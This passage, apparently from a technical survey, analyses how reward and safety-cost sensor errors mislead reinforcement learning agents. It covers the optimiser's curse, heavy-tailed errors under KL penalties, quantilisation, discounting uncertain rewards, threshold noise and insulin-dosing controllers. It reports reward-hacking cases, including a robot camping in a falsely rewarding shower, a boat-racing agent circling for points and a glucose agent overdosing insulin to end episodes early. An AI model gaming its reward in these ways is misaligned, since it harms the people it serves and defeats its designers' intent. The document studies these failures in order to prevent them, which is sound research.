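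The visual judge receives only the instruction and the final screenshot, not the agent's actions. If two agents finish on the same screen but one has deleted an unrelated file on the way, both receive the same reading, even if the judge never misreads a screenshot. To train the agent with a safety cost, the designers would need a sensor that also covers the actions and would have to measure that sensor's miss and false-alarm rates separately.

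## How optimisation selects a sensor's errors

Designers usually measure a sensor's errors while the system behaves normally. This can badly understate the damage, because an agent that searches for high readings doesn't keep behaving normally. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot's sensor always reads 1 in the shower. Suppose the true reward there is 0, and the house has 999 other places to stand, where the readings are accurate. While the robot wanders at random, the shower raises its average reading by only 0.001. Once the robot has learned from the readings, it stands in the shower all day, and its average reading is too high by 1.

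An error's weight in the occupancy identity is proportional to how often the agent visits the state where it occurs. Training shifts the agent's visits towards states with high readings, without changing the sensor's error in any state. Some of those states have a high true reward, but others have high readings only because the sensor overstates their reward.

### Chance errors and the optimiser's curse

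*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose an agent has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and makes an independent, unbiased estimate of each, with normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, so on average the chosen action looks 1.54 better than it is.

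The overestimate grows with the number of options. It is 0.85 standard errors for three options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives about two standard errors for thirty. Selection causes all of the overestimate, since an agent that picked an action before seeing any estimates would have an average error of zero.

In this example the agent's estimate is wrong, but it loses nothing by its choice because all ten actions are equally good. When the actions differ in value, it may also choose badly. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaces some faulty simulation results in the original paper, covers three options with evenly spaced true values. If the spacing is one standard error, the agent finds the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. At two standard errors, it finds the best option 92% of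 the time and the average overestimate is 0.21.

More data shrinks the effect. With a hundred times as many readings, the standard error in the ten-action example falls to 0.1 and the overestimate to 0.154. An agent that keeps learning also corrects part of the error, because it returns to the overrated action, collects more readings and lowers its estimate. It may never correct its estimate of an underrated action, because it has stopped trying that action.

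Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the designers expected before seeing the data. Suppose the true values of actions vary around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and the agent's estimate $v$ has standard error $\sigma$. If both distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(v - m).$$

With $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, one action's estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 1 becomes 1.0, while a second action's estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5 becomes 1.2. The agent should therefore choose the second action, although its raw estimate is lower.

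This correction barely changes the estimate when the readings are precise and the designers know it. At a standard error of 0.1, the estimate of 2.0 becomes 1.98. If the designers wrongly believed that the standard error was still 1, they would halve the estimate and reject what is almost certainly the better action.

### Errors that more data doesn't remove

The sensor reads 1 every time the robot visits the shower. After a thousand visits, the robot has a very precise estimate of the reading, so the Bayesian correction above leaves the estimate almost unchanged. The correction uses only the variation between repeated readings.

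For persistent errors, what matters most is how much the error varies between states, and especially how large the largest errors are. The table compares two error distributions. *Normal* errors have a standard deviation of 1. *Heavy-tailed* errors exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.87. Each entry is the average size of the largest error among the options searched.

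| Options searched | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 135 |

The two sensors would look about equally accurate in an ordinary test. But an agent that can search a million options might find one that the heavy-tailed sensor overrates by more than a hundred, and repeating the reading would give the same result.

### Heavy tails and the penalty for straying

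Developers who fine-tune language models often penalise the model for straying from a reference policy, as mentioned earlier. They usually measure the distance by the *KL divergence*,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q$ gives the probability of each output under the reference policy and $P$ its probability under the trained one. The hope is that the reward is measured accurately enough on outputs like those of the reference policy, so a model that stays close can't exploit the errors.

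*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The reading is $\tilde r = r + x$, where $r$ is the true reward and $x$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the readings are heavy-tailed under the reference policy and have a finite mean, then for any $M$, however high, and any $\epsilon > 0$, however small, some policy has an average reading above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\epsilon$.

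The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$, and let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that the reference policy's reading exceeds it. Raise that probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold alone. Readings above $t$ now contribute at least $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

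For a heavy-tailed distribution, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

If the readings are distributed like the heavy-tailed errors in the table, and $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the policy raises the probability of a reading above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Its average reading rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is only 0.02. Raising the threshold $t$ to a million reduces the divergence to 0.0003, but the average still rises by about 15. If the readings were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average could rise by at most 0.2 at a divergence of 0.02.

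The new policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces outputs with enormous sensor readings. If the true reward is light-tailed, those readings must come from sensor error. Kwa and colleagues show that, in this case, the average true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence between the two policies goes to zero.

The result assumes that the agent's actions fully determine the next state and that the reward depends only on the final state. Both hold for a language model that adds one word at a time and receives a reward for the finished text. The error doesn't have to be independent of the true reward. But the theorem proves only that bad policies with high readings exist, and Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds. With a fixed penalty weight, they think the reading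 and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which could still let the true reward rise. They are more worried about schemes that fix the divergence, because the model can then raise its average reading most efficiently by making rare errors more extreme.

### When high readings still mean high reward

A simpler model of optimisation shows the effect of the tail without a KL penalty. Suppose the agent produces outputs at random and keeps only those with a reading above some threshold. The true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of it. The table gives the average true reward of the outputs the agent keeps.

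| Threshold for the reading | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

If the errors are normal and vary as much as the true reward, true reward makes up about half of a high reading. With heavy-tailed errors, a reading of 100 almost always comes from one huge error, so the true reward is close to its ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The heavy-tailed version requires the true reward's tail to be sufficiently lighter than the error's. The light-tailed version requires the error's tail to fall faster than any exponential and the true reward to have no upper limit.

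Independence matters in the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues give an example with a normal true reward in which the sensor is exact whenever the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it has zero-mean normal noise with a variance of 4. The sensor is therefore unbiased at every true reward. Yet very high readings come almost entirely from the noisy range, so the average true reward stays below 1 however high the agent sets the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need the least help from noise to reach the threshold. In either case, the true reward stops rising.)

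To see which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 sequences of random words or word fragments with each of two open reward models, which are language models trained to predict human ratings. They also used one of the reward models to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though those for one model on random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

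These tests suggest that the errors were light-tailed but don't rule out heavy tails, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. A reward model with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe to optimise. In 2023 experiments by Gao and co-authors, further training against small reward models eventually lowered the true reward. Kwa and colleagues, who cite these experiments, think this probably happened because the errors depended on the true reward.

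A bounded reading can't be heavy-tailed, so the theorem doesn't apply to the pass-or-fail graders of the previous section. Designers can bound other rewards by *clipping* them, which means replacing every value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. But if the sensor was accurate, clipping discards real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose financial returns really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping also doesn't help the shower robot, because a reading of 1 is already within the normal range.

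The KL penalty also limits improvement when the sensor is accurate. If the true rewards of the reference policy's outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, capping the KL divergence at 0.5 prevents the average true reward from rising by more than 1, even if much better outputs exist.

### Choosing at random among good options

*Quantilisation*, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Jessica Taylor, keeps an agent from always choosing the state with the highest reading. In its simplest form, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reading of at least $\delta$, and stays there. A robot that does this might still pick the shower, but it probably won't if many other states also meet the threshold.

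Everitt and colleagues prove a bound on how much the agent can lose, under the assumptions given earlier for limited corruption, with at most $q$ of the $n$ states corrupt. Because those assumptions make high rewards common, at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the states are on the list. In the worst case, $q$ of them are corrupt with a true reward of 0, and the others have a true reward of exactly $\delta$. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

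$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right).$$

A higher threshold excludes more mediocre states but leaves fewer good ones to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/n}$, and since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the regret per step is then at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. With two corrupt states out of a hundred, it is at most 0.26, whereas the Bayesian agent described earlier could lose 0.99. With two out of ten, the bound is 0.69, only a modest improvement on 0.9.

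Random choice helps here because an agent that maximises tends to choose states with inflated readings. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would not help if corruption affected states at random, regardless of which ones the agent preferred.

The agent also has to randomise over states rather than over actions or policies. Many learning agents already take some random actions, but if one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, a random action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time. A quantiliser that chooses between the two states picks each half the time. Sampling from all policies with high readings can fail for the same reason, since most of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state.

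### Quantilisation in a grid world

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had a true reward of 0 but gave a reading of 1. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. *Softmax* Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
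|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's average reading was about 0.92 in every case, so its readings gave no sign of the problem. The quantilisers did far better when there were several goal tiles.

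The differences between thresholds are harder to interpret. Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile have readings above 0.2, so the list of tiles is the same at all three thresholds. An agent that picked evenly among them would average 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 for one, two and four goal tiles. The results for two and four goal tiles are fairly close to these averages. With one goal tile, the two higher thresholds did much worse than the 0.45 expected from the definition, and the gap is too large to be chance. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because most of the tiles have a low reward.

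Results also vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations of up to 0.45 between runs. Because a quantiliser settles on one tile, some robots spend nearly all their time on a good tile and others on the corrupt one, and a designer who deploys a single robot could get either outcome.

If the sensor is accurate everywhere, quantilisation can lose up to $1 - \delta$ per step, because the agent might pick a state whose reward only just meets the threshold $\delta$. With the best threshold for two corrupt states in a hundred, the maximum loss is 0.14. In a boat-racing game, an agent drove in circles hitting the same targets and lost every race. Circling scored about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantiliser would have to give up about 20% of the observed reward to include many winning strategies among those it chooses from.

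Quantilisation wouldn't help with the tank's thermometer, because a constant bias doesn't change how the heater settings rank. Choosing randomly among settings between 76 and 79 °C would average 77.5 °C and give 0.15 less true reward per step than 79 °C, without reducing the bias.

Few real tasks let an agent earn a high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version that samples policies whose rewards come from separate groups of states, but they say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

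### Discounting uncertain rewards

An agent can also give less weight to rewards it is unsure about. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha \sigma_m + \beta \sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of several separately trained estimates of the action's long-term reward, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of several human annotators' ratings. The other constants set the strength of the discount. The experiments mostly used $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, which makes the denominator $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$. An action with an estimated value of 12 and $\sigma_m + \sigma_h = 0.5$ then scores 8, so the agent prefers an action with an estimated value of 10 on which all the estimates and ratings agree.

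When an action's value is negative, the formula wrongly raises its score as disagreement grows. For example, an action worth −4 with a total disagreement of 1 scores −2. Singha proves that more disagreement lowers the score only for positive values. Designers could add a constant to every reward to make the values positive, but the size of the constant would then affect which action scores highest.

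Singha tested the method in grid worlds where the goal gave a reward of 10 and "trap" tiles gave a misleading reward of 4. On a 10-by-10 grid, a standard deep Q-network made about 4,290 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, while Singha's method made 274, or 93.6% fewer. Another table in the paper lists only 10 visits for the same method on a grid of the same size, and Singha doesn't explain the difference.

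It's also unclear whether the agent learned to do the task. On the 6-by-6 grid, an episode lasts at most 40 steps, and each step costs 0.1. The reported true return of −4.0 is what an agent would get for walking 40 steps without reaching the goal. But the reported observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal. The paper gives the gap between these returns as 3.2, although they differ by 13.1.

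The annotators in these experiments were simulated, and one of them gave much noisier ratings on trap tiles than elsewhere, so their disagreement pointed to the traps by design. The version without annotators, which relied only on disagreement between the value estimates, is a fairer test of the idea. It reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, which is encouraging for a small simulation but is only weak evidence about real sensors.

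The method assumes that large reward errors come with high uncertainty. This is reasonable for the chance errors behind the optimiser's curse, because estimates based on few readings tend to disagree. But it fails for the shower, where every visit gives a reading of 1, so the separate estimates converge on the same wrong value and the discount disappears. If the robot has rarely visited the kitchen, it may discount the accurate readings there more heavily than the false ones in the shower. The method also fails to discount the error in the tank's thermometer, because that bias is constant. Singha acknowledges that the method reduces the effect of inconsistent feedback but preserves any systematic bias.

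When the sensor is good, discounting can make the agent reject the best action. Suppose one action is worth 10 and annotators disagree about it by 0.5, while another is worth 7 and they all agree. The discounted scores are 6.7 and 7, so the agent picks the second action and gets 3 less reward, even if the ratings of the first were right on average. More ratings won't fix this, because $\sigma_h$ measures the spread of individual ratings, not the error in their average. Singha also reports that training takes two to three times as much computation as with a single estimate, and that values of $\lambda$ above 10 made the agent explore less and collect less reward.

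## Why safety limits are sensitive to measurement error

When the tank's thermometer reads 1 °C low, the reward is wrong by only 0.1 out of about 2. But if the tank's true temperature is just above the limit, the same error makes the safety cost completely wrong, because the controller records a breach as safe.

Some measurement errors don't threaten a safety limit. If a sensor adds zero-mean noise directly to the safety cost, the average reading equals the true cost for every state and action, so by the occupancy identity the expected total cost is unchanged. With unlimited data, an agent that keeps the expected measured total within its budget also keeps the expected true total within it. Problems arise when the cost depends on a threshold, when the error doesn't average to zero, when the limit concerns more than an average, or when the training algorithm reacts to individual noisy measurements.

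### Thresholds turn noise into bias

The controller has to calculate the tank's safety cost from the temperature reading, so it records a cost of 1 whenever the reading is 80 °C or more. The noise in the reading averages to zero, but the resulting error in the cost doesn't. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a tank at 78 °C causes a false alarm in 15.9% of readings, and a tank at 81 °C is recorded as safe in 30.9% of readings.

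| Liquid | True cost | Average measured cost, noise only | Average measured cost, thermometer also reads 1 °C low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 °C | 0 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| 78 °C | 0 | 0.159 | 0.067 |
| 79 °C | 0 | 0.309 | 0.159 |
| 81 °C | 1 | 0.691 | 0.500 |
| 82 °C | 1 | 0.841 | 0.691 |

More data makes the designers' estimates of these averages more precise, but the averages are still wrong. The errors are largest near the safety limit, which the agent approaches as it seeks more reward.

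A budget of zero no longer works, because normally distributed noise causes some false alarms at every heater setting. Raising the budget to allow for false alarms also allows real breaches. For example, a tank that stays within the limit at 78 °C has the same average measured cost, 0.159 per step, as a tank that spends 23% of its time over the limit at 81 °C and the rest at 70 °C.

Averaging the readings *before* comparing them with the limit reduces these errors. At a fixed heater setting, the average of a hundred readings has noise of only 0.2 °C, so it almost never falls on the wrong side of the 80 °C limit when the true temperature is 78 °C or 81 °C. Averaging the recorded costs instead would leave the errors in the table unchanged. However, averaging the readings makes the controller wait for a hundred of them, and it could hide a short breach.

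Averaging also makes a biased thermometer more consistently wrong. If it reads 1 °C low and the liquid is at 80.5 °C, a single reading misses the breach 60% of the time, while the average of a hundred readings misses it 99% of the time.

Designers can replace the jump in penalty at a threshold with a slope. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses a reward that rises linearly from −1 at a blood glucose of 70 mg/dL to 0.2 at 140. Near 70, a reading error of 5 mg/dL changes the reward by at most 0.09. A slope suits harm that builds up gradually, but if the tank's lining melts at 80 °C, the harm is sudden, and designers still need to know whether the temperature is above or below that limit.

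### A small bias adds up

Suppose a sensor reads the safety cost 0.01 too low at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total is too low by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \times 0.01 = \frac{0.01}{1-\gamma} = 1.$$

If a sensor under-reports the total cost by 1, an agent with a budget of 5 can accumulate a true cost of 6 while its measured cost stays within the budget. With a budget of 1, the same error lets the true cost reach 2, which is double the budget.

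A constant error in the measured cost can change which policies meet a safety budget, because it shifts every policy's measured cost while the budget stays fixed. The same error in the reward would not change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends.

Errors that rescale the cost matter for the same reason. Suppose each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and the budget for the total is 5. If the sensor misses 20% of harmful events and raises no false alarms, the true cost can reach 6.25. If it catches every harmful event but raises false alarms on 1% of about 100 harmless steps, those alarms use up about 1 unit of the budget, and the agent has to keep the true cost to about 4.

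### Sensor noise that looks like danger

Some designers want an agent to avoid unpredictable outcomes, so they penalise the variance of its total reward as well as maximising the average. If the agent calculates the variance from its readings, it includes the sensor's noise. For independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ at each step, the extra variance in the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{2t} \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

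because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma^t$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^{2t}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 50 times the variance of a single reading. In the tank, the noise in the observed reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it adds about 1.4 to the standard deviation of the total.

That can be enough to reverse a choice. Suppose a robot scores each route by its average total reward minus one standard deviation. Route A's true reward has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, and its sensor is accurate. Route B always yields 100.2, but its sensor is as noisy as the tank's. Route A scores 99 and route B appears to score 98.8, so the robot chooses route A even though route B has a higher average and no real variation.

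Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve this. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021) points out that standard methods confuse the two, and proposes a way to estimate each. It describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the dynamics of the world, but sensor noise is also aleatoric, and it isn't a danger to the patient. Designers who know the noise variance can subtract its contribution, but they often can't tell from one sensor alone how much of the variation is noise.

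The same confusion can arise when designers limit individual outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study repeated decisions such as choosing drug doses, where each dose produces a benefit and a toxicity. Because higher doses can have less predictable effects, they don't limit only the expected toxicity, but require toxicity to stay below a threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every decision. A dose meets this requirement if

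$$g\left(\mu + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau,$$

where $g$ rises from 0 for no dose to 1 for a full dose, $\mu$ is the patient's average toxicity at a full dose, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the noise. They say the noise may represent unobserved physiological factors or measurement errors.

Real variation in toxicity and measurement error have very different consequences for the patient. Take $\mu = 1$, $\tau = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose that $g$ is proportional to the dose. If real variation between patients gives $\kappa = 0.1$, the rule permits 64% of a full dose. If a crude toxicity test raises $\kappa$ to 0.2, the rule permits only 54%, although the drug is no more toxic than before. The guarantee applies to the *observed* toxicity, so when some of the noise is measurement error, the guarantee controls how often the test result exceeds the threshold, not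 how often the patient's true toxicity does.

### A penalty weight that stays above zero

Algorithms that train the agent on $r - \lambda c$ typically update the weight $\lambda$ after each batch of experience by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat C - B)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the measured total cost, $B$ is the budget and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent is comfortably within its budget, $\lambda$ should fall to zero and stay there, leaving the agent free to maximise reward.

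Noise prevents this because a batch with an unusually high reading raises $\lambda$, but one with an unusually low reading can't lower it below zero.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent's true cost is always 9. The measured cost is 15 in 40% of batches and 5 in the other 60%, so it is right on average. With $\eta = 0.1$, each batch moves $\lambda$ up or down by 0.5, except that it stays at zero if it is already there and the reading is low. In the long run, moves from any level to the next one up must be as frequent as moves back down. If $p_k$ is the share of time that $\lambda$ spends at $0.5k$, then $0.4\,p_k = 0.6\,p_{k+1}$, and each level is two-thirds as common as the one below it. The weight is therefore zero only a third of the time, and its average is

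$$0.5 \times \frac{2/3}{1 - 2/3} = 1.$$

On average the agent is training on $r - c$, although it has never exceeded its budget.

This calculation holds the policy fixed. In practice the agent would respond by becoming more cautious, which would lower its cost and then the weight, so the average weight would settle below 1. It would stay above zero as long as the measured cost still exceeded the budget in some batches. Halving $\eta$ halves the average weight for a fixed policy, and larger batches reduce the noise, so the effect disappears in the limit of unlimited data and very small adjustments. But smaller adjustments also make the algorithm slower to respond when the agent actually exceeds its budget.

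Noise causes a further problem for algorithms that learn to predict future costs. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned predictors, called *safety critics*, as fragile when cost signals are sparse or noisy. An error in the critic changes both the weight on the cost and the direction in which the agent adjusts its policy.

### When safety is part of the reward

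Instead of using a separate safety cost, designers can subtract a penalty from the reward when something dangerous happens. Any error in the reward is then also an error in the balance between safety and performance, even if the sensor measures the dangerous events perfectly.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which an agent can end the episode by reaching its goal or by entering an unsafe state. In the version without randomness, reaching the goal takes two steps, each with a reward of −1, and entering the unsafe state takes one. The best policy switches from always entering the unsafe state to always reaching the goal when the penalty for the unsafe state rises above 2.

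If the designers choose a penalty of 2.1 and a faulty sensor reads each ordinary step as −1.1, reaching the goal appears to yield −2.2. This 10% error in the ordinary reward makes the agent choose the unsafe state every time, when it would otherwise always have avoided it.

A much larger penalty would avoid this, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slow learning. Their algorithm therefore estimates a suitable penalty from the lowest and highest rewards and values so far. It never discards these extremes, so one faulty reading can have a lasting effect. If ordinary rewards lie between −0.1 and 1 and the sensor once reads 50, the penalty will be at least 50.1 for the rest of training. That error makes the agent safer but slower to learn. A sensor that can't register large rewards could have the opposite effect.

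The event that ends an episode can itself be unsafe. In *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, a simulated patient's episode ended when their blood glucose left a set range, and the reward was negative until then. The agent learned to inject more insulin, which caused dangerously low glucose and so ended the negative rewards. The reward formula created this incentive to end episodes early, but a sensor that reads too low can create the same incentive.

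### Losses that can't be made up

Lost reward can usually be made up later, but many breaches of a safety limit can't. At 79 °C the tank earns 1.9 per step, or 190 in total at $\gamma = 0.99$. If a one-degree error makes the controller hold the liquid at 78 °C, the designers lose 0.1 per step. The total loss is 10 if nobody ever notices, and less if somebody corrects the error. If the error is in the other direction, the liquid reaches 80 °C. If that wrecks the tank, the designers lose the whole 190, even if they discover the error afterwards.

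Rare breaches are also hard to find by testing. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, tested one of their insulin-dosing methods on 9,000 simulated ten-day periods. In 20 of them, glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, a level from which they consider recovery highly unlikely. The first 12 years of simulated data contained no such failure. If 20 in 9,000 were the true rate, a patient would have about an 8% chance of at least one failure in a year. (The simulated patients never eat in response to low glucose, as real patients commonly do, so the figure exaggerates the practical danger.)

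### A test case: insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, which lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can quickly cause a coma or death, while too little leads to chronic complications. Automated systems connect an insulin pump to a *continuous glucose monitor* (CGM), which estimates blood glucose from the fluid under the skin. Most reinforcement learning research on the problem uses simulated patients, so researchers have both the true glucose and the sensor's reading and can use either for the reward.

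Fox and colleagues chose the reading. Their reward is the negative of a risk score calculated from the CGM value. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, use the same score and write it as

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\,\Big(3.5506\,\big((\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $g$ is glucose in mg/dL. The score is 25 at both 70 and 280, and close to zero around 140. Emerson and colleagues' released code, *Offline RL for Safer Glucose Control*, labels the result "the true reward" in a comment but calculates it from the glucose value that the simulator returns as its observation. Xie (2018), in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, which documents the original version of that simulator, describes this observation as the level measured by the CGM. Emerson and colleagues used a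 modified copy, so this is strong evidence but not proof that their reward came from the sensor.

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* defines the reward on the observed state and acknowledges that continuous glucose monitor data are noisy. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) removes the noise by setting the sensor reading equal to the true glucose, so its results can't show how sensor error affects dosing.

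Emerson and colleagues say that pressure on a CGM can make it read as much as 25 mg/dL too low, which is the most specific figure for sensor error. It describes one fault rather than overall accuracy, but an error of that size is enough to distort the reward. A patient at 95 mg/dL has a risk score of 7.6. If pressure lowers the reading to 70, the score rises to 25. When glucose is high, the same error would lower a score of 25 to 19.

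Emerson and colleagues simulated these false lows, making them up to 30 mg/dL deep and up to 30 minutes long, and report that their method could correct for them. However, the released data-collection code calculates the reward before it subtracts the false low, so the error affected the state the agent saw but not the reward it received. The experiment therefore tests how well the agent copes with bad observations and doesn't show whether it can learn from bad rewards.

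The sensor's range causes a more serious problem. Fox and colleagues limit CGM values to 40–400 mg/dL, so a true glucose of 20 mg/dL is read as 40, and the risk score is 84 instead of 211. When they adapted a trained agent to a new patient, they also added 100 to every reward. By the paper's definitions, a patient at 20 mg/dL would then produce an observed reward of about +16 instead of −111.

When training from scratch, Fox and colleagues also added a penalty of 100,000 if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000. On a subset of six patients, this reduced catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2%. The worst possible reading gives a risk of 84 per step, or about 8,400 in total at their discount factor of 0.99. This is far smaller than the penalty, so a faulty sensor couldn't make ending the episode seem better than continuing it. But a sensor whose readings stop at 40 can't detect glucose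 below 10. The penalty must therefore use the simulator's true glucose, which wouldn't be available for a real patient.

Fox and colleagues calculate the everyday reward from the sensor reading and the catastrophic limit from the true glucose. Emerson and colleagues appear to do much the same, with a penalty of the same size whenever the simulator ends an episode. Both sets of results could therefore be too optimistic about training on a real patient, where the sensor would have to supply both signals. Designers can measure the difference in some simulators. For example, the simulator in glucoenv's *Installation & Quick-Start* returns the true glucose and the CGM reading separately.

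The effect of sensor noise on average performance seems modest. The median risk score of Fox and colleagues' agent fell from 6.50, when it had only the readings and its past doses, to 4.24 when the system also received exact meal announcements and gave mealtime insulin automatically. An agent that knew the simulator's full internal state scored 3.58. Most of the improvement came with the meal information, so sensor noise accounts for at most a small part of it. This comparison covers only the simulator's ordinary noise, not a persistent bias or a sensor that comes loose.

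### When caution does harm

A controller can allow for measurement error by keeping well away from the limit. For the tank, this only sacrifices some reward. For a patient, errors in either direction have consequences, because withholding insulin is harmful too. A system that stops insulin whenever the CGM reads below 70 could stop it for a patient whose glucose is actually 90 but who is lying on the sensor, and their glucose would then rise.

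Emerson and colleagues' comparison of several methods that learn from recorded data suggests how caution can do harm. With *conservative Q-learning*, which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, glucose was below 70 only 0.1% of the time, the lowest figure of any method, but in the healthy range of 70 to 180 just 56.2% of the time. With TD3-BC, a less cautious method, the figures were 0.2% and 65.3%. Conservative Q-learning therefore avoided about a minute and a half of low glucose a day but added over two hours of high glucose. It is cautious about unfamiliar actions, not sensor noise, so this comparison is an analogy and doesn't measure the harm from a safety margin.

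Caution doesn't always improve safety. Bethell and colleagues tested a critic that deliberately overestimates costs. This can make the estimates for safe and unsafe actions too similar for the agent to learn much from them. On a robot-arm task, the cautious critic led to a lower average reward than an ordinary safety critic (−1.5 versus 2.0) and a higher average cost (3.9 versus 3.2), though results varied so widely between runs that the differences could be due to chance. On another task, where a simulated car had to reach a goal among many hazards, the cautious critic did slightly better on both measures.

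Designers sometimes have to judge which error is worse when they fill in missing readings. When a simulated continuous glucose monitor dropped out, Emerson and colleagues filled the gap with the target value of 144 mg/dL so that the controller generating the training data wouldn't give a large dose without accurate data. The agent trained on those data couldn't distinguish a filled gap from a real reading of 144. With the more frequent dropouts, patients spent 7.3 percentage points less time in the healthy range. Emerson and colleagues suggest labelling the gaps more clearly so that the agent can respond to missing data instead of mistaking it for good glucose control.

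## Safe controllers that allow for measurement error

A controller that has only thermometer readings must keep the tank some distance below 80 °C, and the designers can calculate how far. Suppose the heater stays at one setting for 100 readings, and the designers want to be 99.9% sure that the liquid is below the limit.

The noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C, so the noise in the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. A normally distributed error exceeds 3.09 standard deviations in a given direction only 0.1% of the time. The noise could therefore make the average too low by 0.62 °C, and the bias could make it too low by another 1 °C. With $n$ readings the safety margin is

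$$1 + 3.09 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For $n = 100$ this is 1.62 °C, so the average reading must stay below about 78.4 °C.

| Readings | Margin for noise | Margin for bias | Highest safe average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 °C | 1 °C | 72.8 °C |
| 100 | 0.62 °C | 1 °C | 78.4 °C |
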